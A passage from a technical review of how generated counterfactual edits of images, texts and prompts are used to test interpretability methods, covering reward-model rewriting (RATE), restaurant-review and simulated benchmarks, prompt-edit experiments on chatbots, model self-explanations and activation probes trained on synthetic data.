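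The agent, SAIA, sometimes mistook a correlated attribute for the one the detector responded to. One detector responded to benches that were either wooden or on a beach. SAIA concluded that the detector responded more strongly to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", presumably because such benches are often wooden. SAIA found both attributes in only one of five models that responded to either attribute, but in four of five models that required both.

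Li and colleagues also checked some of SAIA's findings on real photographs, with two widely used models: CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, and YOLOv8, an object detector. The table gives the average score with the attribute minus the average score without it.

| Model and object | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
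| CLIP, wine glass | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.42 |

In all five cases, the effect had the same direction in the generated images as in the real photographs, so it is unlikely that the generator produced these effects. But the sizes differ a lot, so the generated images don't reliably show how much each attribute matters. The real photographs don't give the true size either. For instance, YOLOv8 detects pedestrians better near crosswalks, but photographs with crosswalks may differ from the others in many ways, such as how close the people are to the camera.

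*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to find out what a classifier has learned about a whole class. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities. The system writes a short description, has the image generator FLUX draw it, and records the probability the classifier gives to the chosen class. One language-model agent then suggests how to improve the description and another rewrites it, for up to 1,000 steps. The system also takes single words from the best descriptions, generates a picture from each, and ranks the words by their pictures' scores.

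The ImageNet classifiers had no planted features, so Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar UNBOX's top five words were to the class name. Random words scored 0.03, while UNBOX's words scored 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer. The researchers also compared the words with captions of the training images and with validation images. They point out that these comparisons give a low score to a correct description of a classifier that relies on the wrong features. The test of attributions against hand-drawn boxes has the same problem.

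Their evidence is better for two collections with known biases. In Waterbirds, most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, and UNBOX produced the words "branch" and "water". The researchers used these words to sort real training photographs into groups, then retrained a classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% they report for retraining with the true group labels. On CelebA, it rose from 47.7% to 90.0%. Because accuracy was measured on real photographs, a bias in the image generator can't explain the improvement.

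UNBOX does not test for generator bias in the ImageNet results, where such bias could matter more. It reports that water, waves and sea animals often trigger ResNet-50's "snorkel" class. But a word's score depends on everything in the picture that FLUX generates for it. If FLUX adds a swimmer with a snorkel when asked for "waves", the classifier may be recognising the snorkel. The researchers inspected some of the pictures, along with heat maps of the regions that the classifier responded to, which should catch obvious cases. A stronger test would be to have people remove every picture that contains a snorkel and then check whether "waves" still scores high.

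## Text edits tested against known effects

Language models make unrequested changes when they rewrite a text, as image editors do when they alter a face. But researchers have done more to check measured effects against known ones for text than for images. Some ask for an edit that the model under test should ignore, so the correct effect is close to zero. Others compare each generated edit with a reference edit from a person or a simulation.

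### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues wanted to know what reward models respond to. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect the response's quality. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so a reward model that gives higher scores to long or cheerful answers can make a chatbot long-winded or cheerful. Most reward models are language models with extra training and are just as hard to interpret.

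Let $f(y)$ be the reward for a response $y$ to a given prompt. An investigator can estimate the effect of a concept, such as positive tone, in three ways:

- The naive estimate is the average reward of the responses that have the concept minus the average reward of those that don't.
- For the single-rewrite estimate, a language model removes the concept from $y$, which gives $y'$, and the investigator calculates $f(y)-f(y')$.
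- For the double-rewrite estimate, the language model then puts the concept back, which gives $y''$, and the investigator calculates $f(y'')-f(y')$.

If a response lacks the concept, the language model adds it and then removes it, and both differences change sign. The investigator then averages over all responses. Reber and colleagues call this double-rewrite method RATE.

They illustrate it with film reviews and a concept that a reward model should ignore, whether the review begins with a vowel. They put typos in 30% of the words of the reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the rewriting, and it fixed the typos although nobody had asked it to. One review went through these stages:

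| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

The single rewrite gives an effect of $-7.6-(-5.6)=-2.0$, as if the vowel had lowered the review's score by two points. The double rewrite gives $-5.6-(-5.6)=0$, because neither of the texts it compares has typos. The naive method has the same problem as the single rewrite. Another review, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.2, so comparing only these two original reviews would give an effect of −2.4.

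### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting is right on average under two assumptions. Let $W$ be the concept, $Z$ everything about a text that the rewriter leaves alone, and $\xi$ everything it may alter by accident, such as typos. They assume that the accidental changes follow the same pattern whether the rewriter is adding the concept or removing it. They also assume that the reward is a sum of two parts,

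$$f = a(W,Z) + b(\xi),$$

so that an accidental change is worth the same number of points in any text.

Let $\xi_0$ be the accidental features of the original, $\xi_1$ those of the first rewrite and $\xi_2$ those of the second. For a response that has the concept, the single rewrite measures

$$[a(1,Z)-a(0,Z)] + [b(\xi_0)-b(\xi_1)],$$

and the double rewrite measures

$$[a(1,Z)-a(0,Z)] + [b(\xi_2)-b(\xi_1)].$$

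The first bracket is the concept effect in both cases. The last bracket of the double rewrite averages to zero, because $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ both come from the rewriter and follow the same distribution. In the single rewrite, $\xi_0$ comes from whoever wrote the original, so the last bracket can have any average.

The first assumption can easily fail for length. Suppose a reward model ignores length but adds 0.5 to the score of any answer with a bulleted list. Suppose also that the rewriter adds a list whenever it lengthens an answer and removes any list whenever it shortens one. The double rewrite would then estimate the effect of length as 0.5, although the true effect is zero, and further rewriting wouldn't help.

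Something similar happened with tone in an example from Reber and colleagues. To make a response more negative, GPT-4o changed what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do into what it is "unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the response positive again. The double rewrite counts the whole 0.070 difference as an effect of tone, but the negative version also makes a different factual claim, which is probably false.

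The second assumption fails if a side change affects how much the concept matters. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point for positive tone, but only in texts without typos, and half of the responses in the data have typos, so the true average effect of tone is 0.5. If the rewriter fixes every typo in both directions, the first assumption holds, but the double rewrite compares only texts without typos and gives an estimate of 1. This is correct for texts without typos but not for the original set of responses.

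Reber and colleagues present the theorem only as proof that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in some situations. They leave the question of how well the method works in practice to experiments.

### Tests with approximately known answers

The full version of the typo test varied how many words had typos. With more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

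In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a small sentiment classifier and estimated the effect of length, which should hardly matter to such a classifier. They selected film reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly linked, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed greatly as the link grew stronger. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

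A third test estimated how much helpfulness raises the score from ArmoRM, a reward model, as the link between helpfulness and complexity in the data was strengthened. The true size of this effect was unknown, but it should have stayed the same. The naive estimate rose, while the rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant.

These results are good evidence that double rewriting removes the influence of correlations already in the data, but weaker evidence that the rewriter's accidental changes cancel. Fixing typos has nothing to do with the first letter of a review, so the first assumption almost certainly holds in the typo test. In the length test, GPT-4o may have added different things than it removed, but most of them would not affect a sentiment classifier's score. They would affect the score from a reward model that favors detail or neat formatting.

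Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models. Developers worry that such models have a "length bias", a tendency to reward answers for being long. The naive estimates suggested a large effect of length, but the double-rewrite estimates were much smaller, and they conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. NCSOFT had built one of the models to have less of this bias than an earlier model. According to RATE, the newer model had improved less than the naive estimates suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complex answers.

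They also print ArmoRM's rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from Reddit. Across these, the single-rewrite effect of length averages 0.019 and the double-rewrite effect 0.002. Much of the difference comes from GPT-4o tidying the answers as it rewrites them. One sloppy answer about video games, with few capital letters, had a reward of 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version had a reward of 0.155, and the reward was still 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened that version.

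But a long comment about the website Digg shows the problem with the first assumption. The original scored 0.137, the shortened version 0.113, and the version that GPT-4o lengthened again 0.110. By then GPT-4o no longer had the details it had cut, so it filled the space with remarks such as that changing sites had been "quite a journey". For this comment, the double rewrite measures the effect of padding. A developer worried that chatbots will learn to pad their answers arguably wants to know that effect, and its small size is reassuring. But it doesn't show that reward models score the longer answers people write the same as shorter ones, because the longer ones often contain more information.

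### Reviews edited by people

For most concepts, nobody knows the effect in advance, so researchers need reference edits. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. They paid people to rewrite each one as if a single aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or not mentioned. Suppose a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter. To make the service positive, the editor makes the waiter friendly, and to leave service out, the editor deletes the waiter. Five people checked each edit, and the collection grew to 15,089 texts.

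Suppose a model $f$ predicts how many stars a reviewer gave. The reference effect is the difference between its outputs for the original review and for the human edit. An explanation method must estimate this difference without using the human edit. The estimate and the reference are each lists of five numbers, one for each star rating, and the method's error is the distance between them.

Abraham and colleagues used matching as a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of better service, they looked for another real review with positive service and the same labels for food, ambiance and noise, and ran $f$ on it. Using a real review avoids unnatural edits, but the second review describes a different meal and has a different author. Most of the established explanation methods they tested still did not outperform matching.

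Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to make the same edits that people had made. Averaged over five models under test and three measures of distance, the error was 0.32 with plain instructions and 0.30 with three examples added. A much smaller model that they trained on human edits reached 0.28. The best of the matching methods had an error of 0.52, and choosing a random review with the right service label gave 0.66.

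Matching is still attractive because it can be up to a thousand times faster than generation. Its main weakness in this experiment was a shortage of suitable reviews to match. The best matching method's error fell to 0.09 when Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the candidate reviews.

They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always rank concepts correctly by the size of their effects. This guarantee can't extend to an editor whose errors are biased toward one concept, like the imagined generator that aged every face it added glasses to. Experiments are needed to show whether a real language model has this kind of bias.

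### Counterfactuals computed in a simulation

The people who edited restaurant reviews had to guess what the reviewer would have written after a different meal. Toker and colleagues object that these edits only approximate the true counterfactuals. For LIBERTy, they built three sets of texts in which a simulation determines the counterfactual. Models predict workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from forum posts about symptoms, and the applicant's quality from job applications.

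Equations with random noise first determine each person's characteristics. GPT-4o then writes a text of about 300 words from a list of these characteristics, a template for the structure, and a "persona" with details such as hobbies or a family story. Toker and colleagues turned off the randomness in GPT-4o's writing so that it adds no further noise.

In one of their examples, a male nurse becomes a woman. The equation for a nurse's department is

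$$D = \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon),$$

limited to the range from 0 to 3. $G$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, $R$ is a code for race that is 0 for this nurse, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Intensive care is department 1 and psychiatric care is department 2. The structural counterfactual takes three steps:

1. **Abduction** fixes the noise at the value it had for the original person. Suppose $\varepsilon$ was 0.8. For the male nurse, $0.5+0.4+0.8=1.7$, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatric care.
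2. **Action** sets the concept to its new value, here $G=0$.
3. **Prediction** recalculates everything that depends on gender, with the old noise. Now $0.4+0.8=1.2$, which rounds to 1, so the female nurse works in intensive care. GPT-4o writes a new interview from the new list, with the old template and persona.

Toker and colleagues recorded the noise when they ran the simulation, whereas with real data they would have to infer it from the original text.

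### Direct and total effects

The nurse's department changed because the gender changed. The direct effect of gender is the change in $f$'s output when gender changes and the department stays the same. The total effect also includes the effect of the change in department. In the simulation's equation for violence, gender and department each have a weight of 0.5, so before rounding, the risk falls by 0.5 because of the gender and by another 0.5 because of the department. If $f$ has learned this equation, an editor who changes only the nurse's gender will measure the correct direct effect of 0.5, but LIBERTy's reference is the total effect of 1.0.

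The two effects are the same in the restaurant reviews, because the causal graph has no arrows from one aspect to another. Gat and colleagues explain how to ask a language model for either effect when the two differ. For the total effect, they tell the model to hold fixed the confounders, which influence both the concept and the text, but let the mediators change. A mediator is a concept that passes on part of the effect, as the department does here. For the direct effect, they tell the model to hold the mediators fixed as well.

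An employer auditing whether a screening model reacts to an applicant's race needs the direct effect rather than the total effect. In LIBERTy's job applications, race affects quality only through education, so a model whose output depends on degrees but not on any mention of race would still show a total effect of race.

Toker and colleagues report that the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 responded less to race, gender and age than models trained on the simulated texts did. They suggest that the developers' safety training may have reduced this sensitivity. The GPT-4o results don't fit this explanation very well, because GPT-4o also responded less to applicants' professional certificates, and in the nurse interviews it was more sensitive to race than the other four models. These figures are all total effects, so we can't tell from them how much of the response was to race itself.

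To measure a direct effect, an edit must change one concept and leave correlated ones alone, which can make the text inconsistent, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes. The edited text may be unlike the inputs $f$ was trained on, and $f$'s output may then partly reflect the inconsistency.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In LIBERTy, matching did better than generated edits. The next table compares the results and, for LIBERTy, also gives the ordering score, which is the share of cases in which a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes raises one of $f$'s outputs more. The models under test differed between benchmarks, so the errors are comparable only within a column.

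| Method | CEBaB error | LIBERTy error | LIBERTy ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated edit, plain instructions | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match with the same concept labels | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by general similarity of the text | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by an encoder trained on the task | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

An ordering score of 0.49 is about what guessing would give. One matching method uses an encoder trained on the task to turn each text into a list of numbers, then picks the text with the most similar list. It did no better than a random choice on the restaurant reviews but was the best method in LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues averaged over three matches for LIBERTy, which probably helped a little, since averaging over ten texts lowered the errors of all the methods that Gat and colleagues tested. But the improvement in their tests was too small to explain the difference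 between the two results.

Toker and colleagues think language models did well on the restaurant reviews because the models imitate human editors. Models and editors both change only as much text as they need to, so a comparison with human edits measures how well a model mimics people rather than how well it estimates a causal effect.

Gat and colleagues partly tested this in an earlier experiment. They built a second benchmark from tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change, with the writer's age, gender and job as the concepts. GPT-4 wrote the reference edits, and ChatGPT made the edits they tested. The generated edits still had a lower error than the best matching method, 0.39 against 0.59, so they can do well without human references to imitate. But GPT-4 also produced its references by editing an existing tweet, and it may edit much as ChatGPT does. Matching was also at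 a disadvantage because it could use only tweets about other topics. The experiment doesn't rule out a broader version of the explanation, that generated edits do well whenever the reference is also a light edit of the same text.

**Direct and total effects.** Another possible reason is that the editor measured direct effects while LIBERTy's references were total effects, but two results suggest this isn't the main reason. If it were, generated edits should have done best where concepts rarely affect one another, as in the disease posts. Only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom there, so direct and total effects are the same for the other five. Generated edits did worst on these posts, with an error of 0.67 and an ordering score of 0.36. Matching on concept labels also roughly estimates the direct effect, because it looks for a text in which all the other concepts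 stay the same, and it did better than generated edits on all three sets.

Changing the instructions made little difference either. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applications with three models under test, and the errors ranged from 0.54 to 0.59. The best matching method had an average error of about 0.28 for the same models and texts. The researchers describe the prompt that names both confounders and mediators as the best and used it in their main experiments, although two of the others had lower errors. Confusion between the two effects probably adds to the error in some cases, such as the nurse's, but it can't explain most of the gap.

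The matching methods in LIBERTy chose texts from the same simulation that produced the references. This seems to have helped most when the model under test had also learned from that simulation. On average, the best matching method's error was 0.26 lower than that of generated edits for the three models trained on simulated texts, but only 0.14 lower for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, which had no such training. When GPT-4o judged job applications, generated edits had an error of 0.43 and every matching method had an error of 0.50 or more, though the edits' ordering score was slightly worse.

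One comparison especially favoured matching because the encoder and the model under test were both DeBERTa models trained to predict the label. The error there was 0.16, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. An encoder so similar to the model under test will tend to pick out the features that model uses, but an investigator examining another company's model may not have such an encoder.

GPT-4o wrote both the original texts and the references, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the edits. GPT-4o wrote each reference from scratch, which introduced side changes. In one example, Toker and colleagues changed a job applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium. The new application also says that she sought opportunities to lead teams and boosted brand visibility, which the original doesn't mention. In the simulation, socioeconomic status directly affects only volunteering, so these additions come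 from GPT-4o's writing, not from the change in status.

An editor who changes only the sentence about the applicant's background will leave out the new achievements. If those achievements would raise $f$'s output, the benchmark counts the difference as the editor's error. Matching may avoid this problem. If GPT-4o tends to give higher-status applicants more impressive careers, that tendency will also appear in the other applications it wrote, from which the matched text is chosen.

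Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the process that produces the texts, so by their definition these references are exact. People rated how plausible it was that the same person had written both texts in parallel worlds, and the average was 4.44 out of 5. This is good evidence that the pairs are believable, but it doesn't show that only the intended concept and its consequences changed. The extra achievements confound the reference itself if the goal is to measure how $f$ responds to socioeconomic status alone.

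The shared source and writer probably explain more than imitation of human editors does, but the evidence is indirect. The generated edits may simply have been poor in some cases. On the disease posts, their ordering score for Llama-3.1 was 0.10, far below chance. This could happen if many edits left the model's output unchanged, since the score would then count the order as wrong.

Toker and colleagues compared GPT-4o's original with Gemini's edit, so the measured effect included any response of $f$ to the change of writer. Double rewriting would be a useful test for this. Gemini would also change the concept back, and the investigator could then compare two texts by Gemini. A large fall in the error would suggest that the change of writer was responsible. Having GPT-4o make the edits would be another simple check.

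### Newer rewriters

All the rewriters in these comparisons are now old. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) edited LIBERTy's disease posts with three later models, Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. They needed texts with many combinations of symptoms to draw a graph of how each model connects symptoms with diseases.

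Each model edits a post and then labels the concepts in the result. The researchers keep the edit only if the target concept changed as requested and no more than one or two of the others changed. If an edit fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. This should remove many of the failed edits that a single attempt would leave in. But the same model makes and checks the edits. It also checks only the concepts on its list, so it would miss a change in writing style. The edits form chains, and the limit on side changes applies to each edit separately, so small changes can build up over the 11 rounds.

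Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the models' judgements of their own edits may be wrong, and suggest human audits or checks by several models. They did not compare the edits with LIBERTy's references or with matching, so it is still unclear whether newer rewriters would reverse the result.

Better rewriters could make fewer side changes, but they can't recover the noise in LIBERTy's simulation from the text. In the nurse's case, any $\varepsilon$ from 0.6 up to 1.6 puts the man in psychiatric care. The woman works in intensive care if $\varepsilon$ is below 1.1 and stays in psychiatric care otherwise. GPT-4o wrote the original interview from a list that is the same in both cases. So even an ideal editor who knew all the equations would get some individual total effects wrong, as would an ideal matching method, though both could still be right about the average over many nurses.

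## Generated text in studies of language models

People can type anything into a general chatbot, so investigators have neither a simulation that produced its inputs nor a set of reference edits for them. They can still edit a prompt, rerun the model and count how often its behaviour changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that has done this for thousands of behaviours.

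### Editing a prompt and counting the answers

CHIVE takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It works in four steps:

1. The model under test answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, looks for something unexpected in the answers. It then writes a yes/no question that detects this behaviour in any single answer.
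3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. The model under test answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the yes/no question to every answer.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, Gemma made this kind of mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

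Karvonen and colleagues turn each selected edit into a claim that the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they discard claims in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true.

The upper threshold protects well against chance, since two batches of 30 answers to the same prompt will almost never differ by 50 points. The lower threshold is less reliable, because an edit that really moves a behaviour from 50% to 80% has about a one in ten chance of showing a change of 15 points or less. Some of the "false" claims therefore probably describe edits with a moderate effect.

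### The edit and the concept

The experiment is strong evidence that this edit to this prompt nearly stops Gemma's mistake. The evidence is Gemma's own answers, so it holds no matter who wrote the edited prompt or how good the investigator is. In the earlier notation, the investigator has measured $f(x')-f(x)$ well. The editing error matters only for claims about which concept the edit changed.

The investigator proposed that Gemma relies on parameter names that suggest a range. But the new names are also shorter and less informative than the old ones, which could explain the result instead. Further edits helped rule out these alternatives. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the mistake, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it, so names don't have to be short to suppress it. `multiplier` and `offset` might have suppressed it because they describe what the function does, but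 `a` and `b` describe nothing and suppressed it too. Several edits that share the intended change and differ in other ways are much better evidence about the concept than many answers to one edit.

Another case is less clear. Gemma had to write a script for a tabloid headline about a *Gilligan's Island* star who gave the crew more than expected, and invented a story about secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity. The proposed explanation was that Gemma writes a charity story when the recipients are a definite group rather than a vague one. But saying that a star gave fans more than expected is also a common way to praise a performance, so the edit may have changed the meaning of "gave". A change of 50 points or more would fit either explanation.

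Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the investigator's explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, and they don't treat them as ground truth. They also filter the claims. In one filter, a judge model that isn't shown the result describes how the two prompts differ and flags edits that changed more than one thing. In another, an agent redoes the edit from the description alone, and they keep the claim only if the result repeats. Each filter keeps about 90% of the claims.

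Repeating the edit is a good way to guard against accidents of wording, because the second version will usually have different ones. But repetition can't remove a side change that the instruction itself causes. For example, anyone told to replace "Crew" with "Fans" will bring in the second meaning of "gave".

An earlier filter removes behaviours without a concrete cause, such as a preference for one character's name when several story elements appear together. The remaining claims are easier to interpret, but readers can no longer tell from them how often a chatbot's behaviour has a concrete cause.

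The claims are still useful for testing explanation methods, because a method can predict the result of an edit without naming the right concept. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit and asked how likely the behaviour was to change. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone. Giving Opus access to any of three tools that interpret Gemma's internal activations didn't help, with scores between 0.808 and 0.812.

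### Real neighbours instead of edits

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps an observer predict what the model will answer in similar cases. Its main experiments avoid generated edits.

Researchers have raised several objections to the usual edits. Unrestricted rewrites can drift away from real data, and an earlier editing method produced medically inconsistent patients when researchers applied it to breast-cancer records. Changing one concept at a time doesn't test how a model combines several. An edit can also change the input so much that it tests something else. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will call a pea as heavy as a dollar bill, an observer must also know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

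The researchers used six tables of records, on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs, along with a collection of moral dilemmas that they paired differently. They used a fixed template to turn each record into a short description, and paired each record with neighbours, other real records that differed from it in at most two features. They tested 18 language models on the resulting 7,000 pairs.

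Five models, four of which were also among the 18, then predicted each tested model's answer to the neighbour, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, which gives a score of 36%. The scores of the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

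Some explanations misled the predictors. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Real neighbours have a clear advantage when two records differ in one feature, because the template guarantees that nothing else in the text changes. When they differ in two, the change in the answer can't be attributed to either feature alone. Unusual combinations of features are rare in real records, so this approach can easily miss a model's odd response to one. It is well suited to predicting how a model behaves on ordinary cases, but less so to separating a concept from the features that usually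 accompany it. It works best when the data already come as a table.

The researchers had gpt-oss-120b edit questions from BBQ, a hand-written set about social stereotypes, and told it to keep the situations possible. On 2,013 pairs, Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 9.4% and Gemma-3-27B's 2.9%, compared with about 35% for both models in the main experiments. The generated edits may have lowered the scores, but explanations may also be less informative on social and ethical questions, since the average score on the moral dilemmas was only 6.0%. Using both kinds of counterfactual on the same questions would help separate these possibilities.

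### When a model edits its own input

A model can generate a statement of what change to the input would have changed its answer, instead of an explanation of the answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such statements are. They used three data sets small enough to list every possible input. One contained 1,600 houses, covering every combination of a limited range of areas and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

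Seven models first predicted whether each house would cost more than $1.5 million, so the researchers knew exactly where each model's prediction switched. They then asked the model to alter each house so that its prediction would flip, and tested the altered house in a new conversation. An edit is valid if the prediction flips. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have worked. For valid edits they measured the excess distance,

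$$d(z,z')-d(z,z^*),$$

where $z$ is the original house, $z'$ the model's edit and $z^*$ the nearest house with the opposite prediction. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the greatest distance between any two inputs in the data set.

The next table gives averages over the seven models. The first column covers predictions of people's income, and the second covers all three data sets.

| Request to the model | Valid edits (income) | Exactly minimal edits (all data) |
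|---|---|---|
| Flip the prediction | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Flip it with the smallest possible change | 36.3% | 14.9% |

With the first request, the edits by OpenAI's o3 flipped its prediction every time, but their excess distance averaged 0.16 on income, 0.42 on houses and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the data, which has 10,000 square feet and four floors. Almost any sensible model would classify that house as expensive, so the flip is very little evidence about o3. With the second request, o3's valid edits were close to minimal, but only around 40% were valid.

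These failures seem to happen because the models are bad at predicting where their own answers switch. Unstable predictions don't explain most of the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of the invalid edits by Llama 3.3 70B remained invalid under every wording. Side changes can't explain them either, because each edit only changed entries in a table.

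Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested free text instead. They had ten open models, with roughly 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, rewrite film reviews and pairs of sentences to flip their own predictions. The share of rewrites that flipped the prediction rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

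Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest open model already had 27 billion parameters. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that explanations improved with size among small models but showed no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. Increasing size may therefore help mainly among smaller models.

The rewrites that Kalyvas and colleagues collected stayed close to the originals, but we can't tell how many were minimal because nobody can list every possible film review. When the researchers asked a model to name the reasons for its prediction before editing them, its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence. However, the edits flipped the prediction less often overall. A human reader would probably prefer these explanations, although they describe the model's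 behaviour less well.

### Generators related to the model under test

When the same model writes an edit and classifies it, it may rely on the same words in both tasks. Suppose a model puts "wonderful" in every positive review it writes, and relies heavily on that word when it classifies reviews. Its own positive rewrites of negative reviews will flip its prediction nearly every time, but positive rewrites by people, who use other words, may flip it only half the time. The flip rate measured on the model's own rewrites is correct for those rewrites but too high for positive rewrites in general.

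A similar problem can arise when a model judges whether an edit flipped the label. A judge that shares the generator's criteria for a positive review may accept edits that a person would reject. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) distinguishes judges that are the same model as the generator, come from the same family or are independent of it.

CHIVE avoids part of this problem by rerunning the model under test. Karvonen and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself. Its opinion of an edit couldn't change whether the edit worked, but it could affect which edits the model tried. A model that is wrong about what drives its behaviour may never test the right change.

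Using the same model could also help if a model knows something about itself that other models don't. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 points higher, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the results of prompt edits on themselves and on each other, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did.

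These results are compatible because the outsiders had different information. In the first experiment, the other model explained its own answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, but GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay and other factors. An observer who reads the wrong model's reasons will make worse predictions. In the second experiment, the outsider had learned from about 24,000 claims about the model it was predicting. With that much evidence, an investigator may lose little by using an unrelated model and would avoid the problem of shared habits.

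### Probes trained on generated text

Generated text can also mislead researchers who study a model's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and detects, for example, whether a reply is harmful. Real labelled conversations are scarce, so researchers often have another language model write the training examples. The probe may then learn to detect that model's writing style along with the intended concept.

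*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested whether probes trained on one variety of generated text were still accurate on another. The texts varied in language, length, tone and style, and none of these differences had a significant effect on accuracy. But the training and test texts came from the same generated collection, so the test couldn't detect the effect of a pattern common to all of them.

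*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared generated conversations with existing data sets as training data for activation probes. The probes used Gemma-3-27B's activations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instruction. Probes trained on samples from the same sources as the test conversations reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated imitations of the test conversations levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Adding more imitations didn't close the gap, but giving the generator prompts based on actual samples raised the AUROC by up to 0.23.

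The probe's score also depended on which model generated the examples. With 590 examples of instruction-following, the probe scored 0.932 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote them and 0.710 when Nemotron-3-Ultra did. A researcher who used only Nemotron could easily conclude that Gemma's activations contain little information about whether a reply follows an instruction.

The existing data sets gave their probes an advantage because the test conversations came from the same sources. The data sets also contained template refusals and other models' replies rather than Gemma's own answers. There is still little solid evidence comparing generated text with a model's natural outputs, so it is unclear how large the gap between them would be. Length and format may widen the gap, since *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

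### Whether models recognise artificial prompts

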